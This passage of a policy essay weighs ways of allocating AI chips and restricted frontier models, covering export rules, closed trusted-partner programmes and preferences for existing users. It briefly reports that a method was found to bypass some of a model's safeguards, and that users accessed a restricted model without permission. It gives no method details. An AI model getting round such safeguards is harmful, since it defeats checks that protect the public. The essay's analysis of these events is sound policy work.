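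The test can also miss dangerous users. A start-up could move its head office from Beijing to Singapore while its engineers and investors stayed where they were. BIS asks suppliers to check ownership and control partly to catch such moves, but that makes the standard less clear. Holland & Knight read the instructions as extending the definition of an ultimate parent from ownership to control. A supplier may then struggle to tell whether a Singapore company with a 20% Chinese shareholder counts.

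Another gap is that the rule covers only data centres outside the United States. National Law Review notes that the rule's text does not cover a Chinese company renting chips in an American data centre. If the danger depended only on who the user is, the data centre's location would not matter. The government can reply that it has other powers over companies operating in the United States, but that is a reason to rely on those powers, which would have to include a way to identify customers.

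Supporters of the headquarters test can say that it measures a company's exposure to its home government, which good security cannot remove. That government can put pressure on the company's managers wherever its chips are. Beijing's influence over the H200 orders is an example. If the fear is that Beijing will direct what Chinese companies do with American compute, the location of their headquarters is relevant evidence.

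This defence works better for companies from China than for those from Israel or Malaysia. BIS cites a higher-than-normal risk of diversion in its five countries, and that risk depends on what each buyer does with its chips. A Malaysian buyer that accepts inspections and reports its customers could pose less risk than a badly run American subsidiary nearby. A headquarters test may be a reasonable first filter in those countries, but a company that fails it should be able to qualify through its conduct.

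### The cost of qualifying

A data centre with no Chinese customers still has to prove that it has none. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers and operators may need to know who their customers' customers are, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to find out. A large cloud company can insist on new terms, but a small operator that rents half its capacity to one reseller may have to accept a refusal. BIS would then presume that the operator's chip supplier knew of a restricted use.

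Many of these costs are also roughly fixed. For illustration, if checking customers and keeping records cost $2 million a year, an operator with 1,000 chips would pay $2,000 per chip and one with 100,000 would pay $20. Official estimates give little idea of the real costs. For the Diffusion Rule, BIS expected 800 more filings and estimated that a licence application would take 29.6 minutes, which might cover filling in the form but leaves out the cost of guards, secure networks and lawyers.

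An authority can reduce this advantage by asking less of small buyers. The Diffusion Rule required sellers to send BIS an allied buyer's certificate only if the buyer was receiving 253 million TPP in total, or about 16,000 H100s. The authority could also let several small data centres share an auditor, or let a buyer use one security certificate with every supplier.

Some of the cost should remain, though. A small data centre that cannot afford to keep thieves out or find out who is using its chips is a riskier place to put them, and a standard based on risk should exclude it. The objection is strongest against costs that do not improve safety, such as answering the same questions in a different format for each supplier.

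### When "case by case" replaces the standard

Legal 500 takes case-by-case review of data centres to mean that BIS is open to granting licences, but notes that the rule leaves unresolved which factors BIS will consider. Two operators with identical security could therefore receive different decisions, and neither could show that BIS had departed from its own test. A company that wanted to improve its chances would not know whether to hire guards, drop a customer or lobby officials.

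BIS has published factors for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil: the effect on American security and foreign policy, the quality of the country's export controls, and how well the country works with BIS on enforcement. An applicant has no control over the last two. Other companies' behaviour could also worsen its position, because BIS has said it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or downgrade those countries' export status, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

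BIS has also kept the power to extend the requirements. It can add countries to the five, and it can use an is-informed letter to notify a company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. A company that meets every published condition may therefore still need a licence later.

The case for this discretion is that people who want to evade a fixed test can read it and plan around it. In 2023 BIS added a limit on performance density, a measure of computing power relative to chip area, because buyers could otherwise combine many smaller chips to match the power of restricted ones. A standard that can change only through a new 132-page rule will sometimes change too slowly, while an is-informed letter lets officials act on intelligence about a particular buyer.

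Officials have good reason to keep a power to refuse or intervene, but they don't have to assess every application from scratch. BIS could publish the security and customer checks it expects, presume approval for data centres that pass them, and require officials to state a reason for any refusal. It already presumes approval for buyers in the UAE. Officials could still stop a suspicious transaction, and ordinary applicants would know what they had to do.

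## The case for a closed list of approved users

Writing a standard, checking applicants against it and hearing their complaints can take months. There may not be that much time when a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Attackers can break in through the same flaws that defenders want to repair, so it matters a great deal who gets the model first. A developer that already knows who maintains the most widely used software can contact fifty organisations in a few days and withhold the model from everyone else.

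Suppose a popular program has 100 serious flaws that a new model can find, and its maintainers can repair ten a week. If they get the model eight weeks before anyone else, they can repair 80 of the flaws before attackers can use it. If everyone gets it on the same day, attackers can choose among all 100. The head start protects everyone who installs the repaired version, whether or not they are on the list.

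An incomplete and even slightly arbitrary list can still do a lot of good, as long as it includes the people who can repair the most important software. The developer will also find it easier to watch fifty customers than five million.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic made such a list in April 2026, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, from the general public. Under Project Glasswing, about 50 organisations could use the model to look for flaws in their own software and in open-source code. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered up to $100 million in usage credits. In *Warner Statement on Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, the Democratic senator Mark Warner (2026)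 applauded the companies for sharing information and computing capacity.

By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, about 200 per partner, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, many of them working in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware.

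Anthropic said that a successful attack on the code of any of the Glasswing partners could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That figure was not a cut-off, since Anthropic applied it only to "most" partners. New partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Glasswing was a closed list because a company that met those requirements and served 200 million people still had no right to join.

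The 100 million figure measures how much harm an attack on the partner would do, whereas a security standard measures how well the partner would guard the model. The figure favours organisations whose software many others run. A community bank with 20,000 customers would fall far short of it, but the bank probably uses an operating system and a database from companies that would meet it. A listed company can repair a flaw in the database for every bank at once, but nobody on the list is likely to look for flaws in a payment program that the bank wrote for itself.

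Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck had moved from finding software flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. This gives some support to a short list, because a thousand extra users could send volunteer maintainers reports faster than they could read them. But it is a reason to list people who can repair software, which is not quite the same as listing large companies.

Anthropic didn't present the list as a lasting arrangement. It expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards against misuse. It also thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and its 200 or so partners were at most about 0.1% of that number. It didn't release a Mythos-class model generally because neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards that would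 reliably block attackers without also blocking defenders.

### Daybreak

OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak, but it started from a principle close to an open standard. According to CyberScoop, the company had written that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to admit as many legitimate defenders as possible, based on verification and other signs of trust.

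In practice OpenAI still chooses its partners. A company that wants to join submits a form, and OpenAI's staff get in touch if they think the company's work is a good fit. Fit is a looser criterion than harm to 100 million people, and an applicant would struggle to prove that it qualified.

Daybreak also gives different users different models. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* describes two tiers. One of them, Daybreak Blue, offers general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Some members can also use GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is less likely to refuse higher-risk tasks. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* says OpenAI restricts this model to approved users. Tiered access lets a developer admit a company it only partly trusts without giving it every model.

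The partners include Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco, Sophos and Cloudflare, which use the models to protect their customers. A hospital that could never join Daybreak itself might therefore benefit by hiring one of them. OpenAI says the safeguards on such work can include identity checks. Open-source software has a separate route called Patch the Planet, which OpenAI founded with Trail of Bits, a security company, to help maintainers turn findings into repairs. More than 30 projects, including Python and the file-transfer tool cURL, had committed to it by June, according to ITPro.

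### The government's first objections

Federal agencies also wanted access to Mythos Preview, even though the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reported that the White House was discussing terms with the company, and that civilian departments such as Energy and Treasury could use the model to look for weaknesses in the power grid and the financial system.

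When Anthropic planned to admit more companies in April, the government reportedly opposed the plan because of a lack of compute. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* attributes this to the Wall Street Journal and quotes Anthropic's reply that compute was not a constraint. The government presumably feared that each new partner would leave less computing time for federal agencies. If so, it was worried about total use, not about whether the companies waiting to join could be trusted. Anthropic could have addressed that concern by reserving a share of its capacity for agencies.

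In early May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios reported in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) that AI companies were cooperating partly to avoid more drastic measures.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, the day Anthropic announced its 150 new partners. The order (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) told officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", organisations that may use a model before the public can. They could also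 work with the government to choose those partners.

The order contains no criteria for choosing approved users and no way for a rejected organisation to appeal. It also creates no rights that anyone could enforce in court against the government. Trump did tell officials to help agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". He also stated that nothing in the section on frontier models authorised a mandatory licence for releasing such models.

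### The letters of 12 and 26 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners and put Claude Fable 5, which used the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, on general sale. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic to block foreign governments, companies and individuals from using either model, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported.

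The restriction also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. American export law can treat giving them controlled technology as an export, known as a deemed export. Anthropic could not reliably verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Lutnick had meant to exclude foreigners, but American defenders lost the models too.

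Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. It argued that the method was narrow and exposed only capabilities that other public models already had. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) says the research firm Gartner called this the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using.

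Insurance Journal (2026) contrasted the letter with the order signed ten days earlier, noting that Trump had said he was not creating a licensing regime for AI models and that his administration had then moved to create one. The administration could answer that the order limited only what its own section on frontier models authorised, and that the letter relied on export controls, but this distinction would have been little help to a company whose product was suddenly unavailable.

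On 26 June Lutnick partly reversed the ban. He listed more than 100 American companies and government agencies in an annex and allowed them to use Mythos 5 without an export licence, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. It was much easier to apply than the first letter, because Anthropic had to check whether a customer was on the list and no longer needed to know each user's nationality.

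The annex restored access for some earlier users, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, observed that it mirrored Anthropic's own strategy of starting with a select group. But Lutnick didn't mention Fable 5, so for the next few days about a hundred organisations could use the more dangerous version while nobody could use the one Anthropic had made safer for the public. This makes some sense if the government was mainly worried about who the users were, but much less if it was worried about what the model could do.

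OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to its own short list the same day. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the government had asked for a limited preview and that OpenAI had shared the partners' participation with officials. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) went further, saying that there were roughly 20 customers and that the administration had approved them. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, said that the administration was approving access customer by customer.

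The government withdrew its controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that by then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help with testing, and a share of its compute for government research. After the controls ended, the company was still coordinating with officials on extending Mythos 5 to other Glasswing partners at home and abroad.

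GPT-5.6's preview ended in July, after the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated the model. Quartz notes that the restricted release went beyond the voluntary reviews in the June order because it produced a government-curated list of users.

### Gold Eagle and the two accounts of who decides

The White House launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle on 14 July, as the June order required. Its official job is to coordinate software repairs. Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, quotes an official who wanted to stop companies from wasting effort scanning for the same flaws. Government and industry engineers would confirm which flaws were real and decide which to fix first. Anyone can report a flaw through a public website, even anonymously, according to Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation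 Platform Takes Flight*.

The White House declined to name the companies taking part. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) adds that the administration had not specified which agency would run Gold Eagle day to day, or how it would protect sensitive data. That matters because a collection of unrepaired flaws would be very useful to an attacker.

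Within days CNBC reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the Gold Eagle clearinghouse would also put the White House in charge of approving which companies could use new models (story reproduced in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). According to one source, the government would have to explicitly approve each partner for future releases through programmes such as Glasswing and Daybreak.

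A White House official told CNBC that the government did not approve releases by private companies. The official said that testing and meetings were voluntary, and that companies alone decided when and how widely to release a model.

The published documents fit the official's account better. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* treats the Gold Eagle clearinghouse as separate from the order's process for model access, and says that joining the clearinghouse imposes no licensing requirement. CNBC's anonymous sources may have confused Gold Eagle with the model access process, in which developers and officials choose trusted partners together.

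But the events of June cast doubt on the word "voluntary". Anthropic had lost two products in one evening, and two weeks later OpenAI accepted a restriction that it said it disliked. Both accounts could be accurate in a narrow sense, because a company may formally make the final decision while knowing that officials can block the model if they dislike its choice of partners. An organisation that wants access may therefore not know whom to persuade.

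### The trusted-partner programme up to December 2026

Many organisations wanted access. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted-partner programme as perhaps one of the hottest tickets in corporate America, and reported confusion outside the administration about how the programme worked.

The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had still not released it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A coalition of groups from the left and right called for its publication. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that large AI companies had seen the document but open-source developers largely had not. Large companies could therefore prepare for a government review knowing rules that smaller rivals had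 to guess.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also lost its early access. Bloomberg reported in September that the administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities judged them secure, and that Anthropic had not given the institute the latest version of Mythos. Three months earlier, the institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. According to NDTV Profit, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced in October that the institute would regain pre-release access to models for testing. He had lobbied for the change and credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together.

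Restoring a qualified tester to the list was probably good for safety, but the way it happened was odd. The institute's expertise had not changed between its exclusion and its return, and few testing bodies can call on a minister or a king for help.

On 3 December administration officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss a separate accord on AI safety. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These commitments cover how developers supervise their models, not how a hospital or a software company can become a trusted partner. As of early December, the administration appears to have published neither criteria for choosing trusted partners nor a way to appeal against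 exclusion.

Officials have a reason to keep the details of hacking tests secret, since attackers could learn from them which models to steal and what to try with them. That reason doesn't apply to the conditions for membership, because telling a water company that it needs background checks and a separate network would reveal nothing about what the model can do.

### When a temporary list becomes permanent

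OpenAI wrote that the government's access process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from developers, businesses, defenders and partners abroad. The company sells access to its models, so it has an interest in a wide release. It still cooperated, saying that a short preview was the best route to general availability.

Supporters of the list can point out that this is roughly what happened, since the preview lasted only a couple of weeks. A delay that short does most users little harm. Mythos 5 is a harder case, because it has few safeguards and its developer never meant it for the general public.

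Even if each restriction is short, the practice may become permanent, because developers keep producing more capable models and the argument for giving defenders a head start applies to each one. The obvious remedy is to have each restriction expire after, say, 60 days unless officials give reasons for renewing it. Defenders would still get their head start, and everyone else would know how long they had to wait.

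Other critics objected to how the government acted. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that political appointees were choosing companies one at a time, with no law or oversight. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the June ban had a factual basis.

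This criticism weakens the case for the 12 June letter more than the case for a list. The experts were defending public access to Fable 5, a model with strong safeguards, and one can agree with them and still want to restrict Mythos 5 to a few hundred defenders. The need for speed is also a poor excuse for the lack of process. Officials may have to draw up a list within days, but they can still explain it a month later and hear from those they left out.

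### Smaller and foreign defenders

A list based on the size of the possible harm will mostly contain large organisations. Smaller organisations have fewer security staff, so they might gain more from a model that does some of the work. Gold also notes that open-source software runs almost everywhere, but volunteers often maintain it without the time or money to secure it.

Small organisations without access still benefit from repairs made by others, as with the bank's database, and can hire a security company that has access. Mboizi (2026), in *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*, reports that in September OpenAI also committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support over six months, giving priority to defenders with few resources. The subsidy helps organisations that could pass the checks but couldn't pay, but not those that fail because nobody at OpenAI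 thought their work was a good fit.

Anthropic had just extended Glasswing to more than 15 countries when Lutnick limited his annex to American institutions, which left out foreign defenders. European officials and other allies told Semafor they were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) described the administration as keeping the most powerful models from allies and judging those countries by how much they helped the United States win the AI race.

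Excluding allies can defeat the aim of protecting American networks. An American factory may run control software from a German company, and a flaw in that software is just as dangerous as one in American software. The government's answer is that foreign partners can have troubling ties. Officials had reportedly worried that one Mythos partner, a South Korean telecommunications provider, was too closely linked to China. That concern is a reason to examine the provider's ownership and staff, but a weak reason to exclude foreign companies with no such links.

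Excluded users can also go elsewhere. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, warned against restricting American models. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Axios in June that Chinese models would be an attractive backup for some uses, though he thought no other country was close enough in chips and data centres to worry the administration. A month later, the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which CNBC said had largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

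General performance and hacking skill differ, so Kimi K3 may not have matched Mythos 5 at hacking. But a closed list gives defenders a head start only while attackers have nothing comparable. Once attackers can get a similar model from another supplier, excluding a German water company from the list no longer keeps that capability from them, and the company has to defend itself with a weaker tool than theirs.

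## The case for favouring those who already have access

When an authority first limits compute or model access, some organisations already have some. A prior-use preference lets them keep their access, or gives them more than newcomers get. The rule is easy to apply because officials can set the shares from last year's delivery records, without judging anyone's character or prospects.

One argument for favouring existing users is fairness. A company that built a data centre around a particular chip, with cooling and networking to match, can't recover all the money it spent if it loses its supply. The investment was legal when the company made it. If governments often wipe out such investments, the next company will want a higher return before it builds anything. The argument is strongest for money spent before anyone expected a limit, and it weakens as the owner earns the money back.

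Withdrawing a service can also do more harm than never providing it. A hospital that runs its scheduling on a model can't go back to its old system overnight, while one that never had the model still has a working system. In the earlier example, a unit of compute is worth 5 a year to firm A and 8 to firm C. If taking a unit from A also disrupts its customers' systems, causing a one-off loss of 4, moving it to C isn't worthwhile for a single year, because the gain is only 3. Over two years the gain is 6, which exceeds the loss. Disruption is therefore a good reason to move access gradually, but not to rule out moving it.

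An existing user also has a record. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can look through a year of a customer's requests, whereas a newcomer may have only promises to offer. But the record means little unless somebody examines it. Firm B, for example, used 40 units last year and still fails the security standard. If the authority cares about good conduct, it can accept a clean record as evidence under an open standard and let newcomers demonstrate good conduct in other ways.

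The last argument is political. Letting incumbents keep their shares may be the only way to get any limit passed. Companies that already have access know exactly what they would lose under a limit and can hire lobbyists to stop it, while the start-ups that would benefit from a fairer division may not exist yet. Someone who thinks the limit would prevent a catastrophe should be willing to accept a lot of unfairness to get it.

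### Past use and the four firms

If the authority divides its 100 units by last year's use, A gets 60, B gets 40, and the newcomers C and D get nothing. A produces 300 of value and B produces 120, for a total of 420, compared with about 542 under the proportional rule. The most valuable division, ignoring the security standard, would give all the compute to the two firms that past use excludes, with 60 units for C and 40 for D, for a total of 720.

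That result comes from the invented numbers, and incumbents will sometimes be the best users. But having had access last year is weak evidence that they are, unless they had to outbid others for it.

The rule also increases the value lost under the cap. Without a cap, the four firms would use 240 units and produce 1,300 of value. A cap of 100 allocated by past use loses 880 of that value, so it is worthwhile only if the other 140 units would do more than 880 of harm. With proportional shares, the threshold is about 758. A government that favours incumbents to win their support for a cap therefore needs a stronger case for that cap.

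### If firms can resell their licences

Ronald Coase argued in "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960) that if people can bargain at no cost, a right ends up with whoever values it most, regardless of who held it first. In the example, A would rather sell a unit for 5.5 than keep it for a use worth 5, and both C and D would pay that price. C therefore ends up with 60 units and D with 40 whichever rule the authority used, and the rule affects only who receives the scarcity rent.

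| | Divided by past use | Divided in proportion to requests |
|---|---|---|
| Total value without resale | 420 | 542 |
| Total value with free resale | 720 | 720 |
| A's income from selling at 5.5 | 330 | 183 |
| B's income from selling at 5.5 | 220 | 138 |
| Total value if each transfer costs 2 per unit | 560 | 627 |

In the last row, resale costs 2 per unit, which covers checking the buyer and moving the licence. D would therefore lose by buying from A, because a unit is worth only 1 more to D than to A. If the authority first allocates licences by past use, C buys all of B's units and 20 of A's, and D gets nothing. If it allocates them by requests, D keeps the 16.7 units it received.

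Hahn and Stavins (2012), in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*, call Coase's result the independence property when it applies to pollution permits. If it holds, a government can fix the total number of permits and let the legislature win support by giving them to various interests, without raising the total cost or weakening the limit. This is the strongest form of the political argument for favouring prior users. But the property can fail when permits are costly to trade, some firms dominate the market, or allocations depend on later behaviour.

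AI licences don't meet the first of these conditions, so the loss in the example remains. An exporter normally can't sell its export licence to another firm, and a Glasswing partner can't sell its account to a water company. This is partly deliberate, because an authority that chose its licensees for security reasons doesn't want them to choose their own replacements.

A newcomer without a licence can still get some of the benefit by buying services from a company that has one. A company with licensed chips can rent out computing time, and a security firm with access to a restricted model can examine a client's software. But the newcomer has to pay the incumbent, which may be a competitor.

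### When this year's use earns next year's share

A preference based on past use can also change how firms behave. If the authority recalculates shares from recent use, each unit a firm uses now increases its future share.

Suppose two firms each need 40 units of compute this year and have licences for 60. Next year the authority will divide 100 units between them in proportion to this year's use. If both use only what they need, each gets 50. But if one of them runs another 20 units of pointless jobs, it will account for 60 of the 100 units used this year and get 60 next year. If each wasted unit costs 1 to run and each extra unit next year is worth 3, the firm spends 20 to gain 10 units worth 30.

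The other firm faces the same calculation. If it does nothing, it loses 10 units worth 30, which it can get back by spending 20. The authority was trying to restrain the use of compute, but it has given both firms a financial reason to waste it, so both run pointless jobs. Each gets 50 units as before, and total use rises from 80 units to 120.

Lange and Böhringer (2003), in *On the Design of Optimal Grandfathering Schemes for Emission Allowances*, found that the formula needed to avoid such effects depends on whether the trading system is open or closed. In a closed system, where firms trade a fixed total among themselves, the authority can base part of the allocation on each firm's earlier emissions without distorting its choices. Every firm gets the same reward for emitting another tonne, so the permit price rises but total emissions stay at the cap. Basing the allocation on earlier output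 would distort firms' choices even in a closed system, because it rewards them for producing more than they otherwise would.

The two firms in the compute example don't have this protection, because they can't trade and had spare licences to waste. AI licences can't be traded either, and a licence that lets a customer use as much as it likes also gives it spare access to waste.

If the base year has already ended, firms can't increase their use to get a larger share, but a fixed base year becomes outdated. Shares based on who bought chips in 2022 would leave out most of today's AI companies. If officials later choose a newer base year to correct this, firms will expect them to do it again and will have a reason to use more now to get a larger share later.

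### Free allowances in the EU emissions trading system

Since 2005 the European Union has required power stations and large factories to surrender one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Governments had to give away at least 95% of the allowances in the first phase, up to 2007, and at least 90% in the second, up to 2012. They mostly based the shares on past emissions, which made the system easier for industry to accept.

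Firms could trade the allowances, so giving them away affected who got the money much more than who polluted. At €20 a tonne, a coal plant that emits 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour uses €18 of allowances for each megawatt-hour. Its owner could have sold those allowances, so it counts the €18 as a cost even if it got them free. Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen estimated in *CO2 Cost Pass-Through and Windfall Profits in the Power Sector* (2006) that German and Dutch power companies passed on 60% to 100% of this cost to their customers, who were in effect paying the scarcity rent to the companies.

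Since 2013 most power companies have had to buy their allowances. Factories still receive some free, but under a different formula:

free allowances = benchmark × past output × exposure factor

The benchmark is the average emissions per tonne of product at the cleanest 10% of plants in the EU. The exposure factor is 1 for industries at high risk of moving production abroad, and lower for others. (Officials may scale the result down to keep the total within a limit.)

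With a benchmark of 0.7 and a factor of 1, a plant with past output of a million tonnes a year gets 700,000 allowances. If it emits 900,000 tonnes, it has to buy another 200,000. A cleaner plant of the same size that emits 650,000 tonnes can sell 50,000. So the EU still favours plants with a history of production, but it no longer gives a dirty plant more than a clean one. It also sets allowances aside for new plants and applies the same benchmarks to them.

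The EU has had more trouble updating its allocations. From 2013 to 2020, a plant whose output fell below half its historical level lost half its free allowances for the following year. Branger and colleagues (2015), in *EU ETS, Free Allocations, and Activity Level Thresholds*, found that cement companies had raised output at some plants to stay just above that threshold. Since 2021, officials have adjusted the allocation when a plant's two-year average output differs from its historical level by more than 15%. This removes the sudden loss of allowances at 50%, but a plant can still gain allowances by producing more.

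Emissions from the power stations and factories in the system had fallen to about half their 2005 level by 2024. The falling cap, cheaper renewable power and other policies all contributed, so the drop is weak evidence on whether free allocation was a good idea. But it does suggest that a government can start by favouring existing users and still end up with a strict limit.

### Airport slots

At a crowded airport an airline needs a slot, which is permission to take off or land at a particular time. Under the EU's 1993 slot regulation, an airline that uses at least 80% of a series of slots has a right to the same series in the next equivalent season. An airline with a weekly slot over a 30-week summer must therefore use it at least 24 times to keep it for the following summer.

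The requirement stops airlines from holding slots just to keep rivals out. But it makes the twenty-fourth flight worth far more than its ticket sales, because all 30 of next summer's slots depend on it. When passenger numbers collapsed in the pandemic, airlines had a reason to fly nearly empty aircraft. The EU suspended the requirement in March 2020 and later brought it back at a lower level. Lufthansa said in December 2021 that even the lower requirement would force it to operate about 18,000 unnecessary flights that winter to protect its slots. The European Commission replied that airlines could already claim exceptions.

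Slots that airlines give up or lose go into a pool with any new slots, and new entrants have first claim on half of it. At a full airport, the pool is tiny. If incumbents keep 98 of every 100 slots, newcomers have first claim on only one. An airline also no longer counts as a new entrant once it has more than a handful of slots a day, so the reserve stops helping it before it can grow into a serious competitor.

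Where the rules allow it, airlines that want more slots usually have to buy them from an incumbent. In 2016 Oman Air reportedly paid $75 million for one pair of slots at London Heathrow.

A compute authority could avoid the problem by taking the reserve from the total rather than from what incumbents return. If it set aside 20 of the 100 units for newcomers and divided the rest by past use, A would get 48, B 32, C 12 and D 8. Total value would rise from 420 to 480. The authority could then enlarge the reserve every year, which would protect recent investments temporarily.

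### Who was already using Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more organisations access to Mythos Preview, for a total of about 120. Officials told the company they objected because of security, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*. Some also feared that the added users would leave too little computing power for the government, which Anthropic denied. If fixed capacity were divided equally, going from 50 users to 120 would leave each existing user with about 42% of its previous share.

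Officials seem to have been favouring the government over companies, which needs a different defence from favouring existing users over newcomers. This resembles a preference for existing users because the National Security Agency was already using the model, as Axios reported. But the administration was also working to get access for more agencies, and those agencies were newcomers too.

The security objection isn't a reason to favour earlier users either. Lowenkron and Anderson (2026), in *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access*, report that a small group in a private online forum accessed the model without permission on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. That might be a reason to delay any expansion, but it isn't evidence that the first 50 organisations were safer than the next 70. In any case, Anthropic announced its 150 new partners about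 five weeks later.

There is also little evidence that the June annex, which restored Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, favoured past users. According to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic wins Commerce Department clearance to restore Mythos 5* (2026), many of these institutions had taken part in Glasswing. Shopifreaks, an e-commerce newsletter, gives no source for this. The claim is plausible, but Anthropic and the Commerce Department were both looking for trustworthy organisations with important systems to defend, so their choices would have overlapped even if nobody in the department had considered past use.

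The parts of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter that Semafor quoted mention "appropriate safeguards" and "trusted partners", but not earlier access. Reliance on the model would have been a weak reason to favour existing users, because Mythos 5 had been available to a small number of partners for only three days before the ban, though some had been working with Mythos Preview since April. Better evidence that the department favoured existing users would be a case where it admitted a Glasswing partner but not a similar organisation that had not been one.

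### Ninety days for existing data centres

The Diffusion Rule gave early buyers a modest advantage, because chips exported before 2025 didn't count towards a country's cap. A Polish company with 20,000 H100s could have kept them all and still applied for part of Poland's new allowance, though with no better claim to it than a company with no H100s.

The November 2026 rule on rented compute gives existing users even less. According to Morrison Foerster, a data centre that was already providing "significant" compute to companies from China or other restricted countries must get a licence within 90 days to continue, or "face future export restrictions". The rule took effect on 19 November, so the deadline is 17 February 2027. Shipments already in transit have a separate 30-day allowance.

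Katten calls the 90 days a transition period, which seems right. For example, a data centre in Thailand might have 10,000 H100s and rent 2,000 of them to a Chinese company. Those 2,000 chips total about 32 million TPP, well over the threshold of 12 million. The data centre can keep serving the customer while it seeks a licence, whereas a supplier to a new data centre with the same plans needs a licence before it delivers the chips. But BIS hasn't promised to approve the older operator or give it a larger share. The operator could also lose its head start through no fault of its own, because it must have the licence by the deadline, not just have applied for it.

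A true preference would give the older operator an advantage in the licensing decision itself. For example, BIS could presume approval for the amount of compute the operator was renting out before the rule and review only the increase. This would protect an operator that had relied on being able to rent out that compute, but it would also let Chinese companies keep much of the access that the rule aims to restrict.

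It is also unclear what the 90-day licence does. WilmerHale note that the rule doesn't identify the prohibition such a licence would lift. They also note that it doesn't define "significant", although BIS probably means the 12 million threshold, so an operator renting out 10 million TPP can't be entirely sure it is safe to do nothing.

The rule's exceptions for "approved" chip designers and for preapproved entities in the United Arab Emirates depend on earlier approval, though they could also be mistaken for preferences based on prior use. A designer that had used foreign foundries for ten years without that approval would not qualify on the basis of its history.

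Data centre operators have a good argument that they relied on earlier guidance. WilmerHale quote BIS guidance that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations, since the provider ships nothing to the user. A company that read this guidance and built a data centre in Thailand could reasonably have thought it was following the law.

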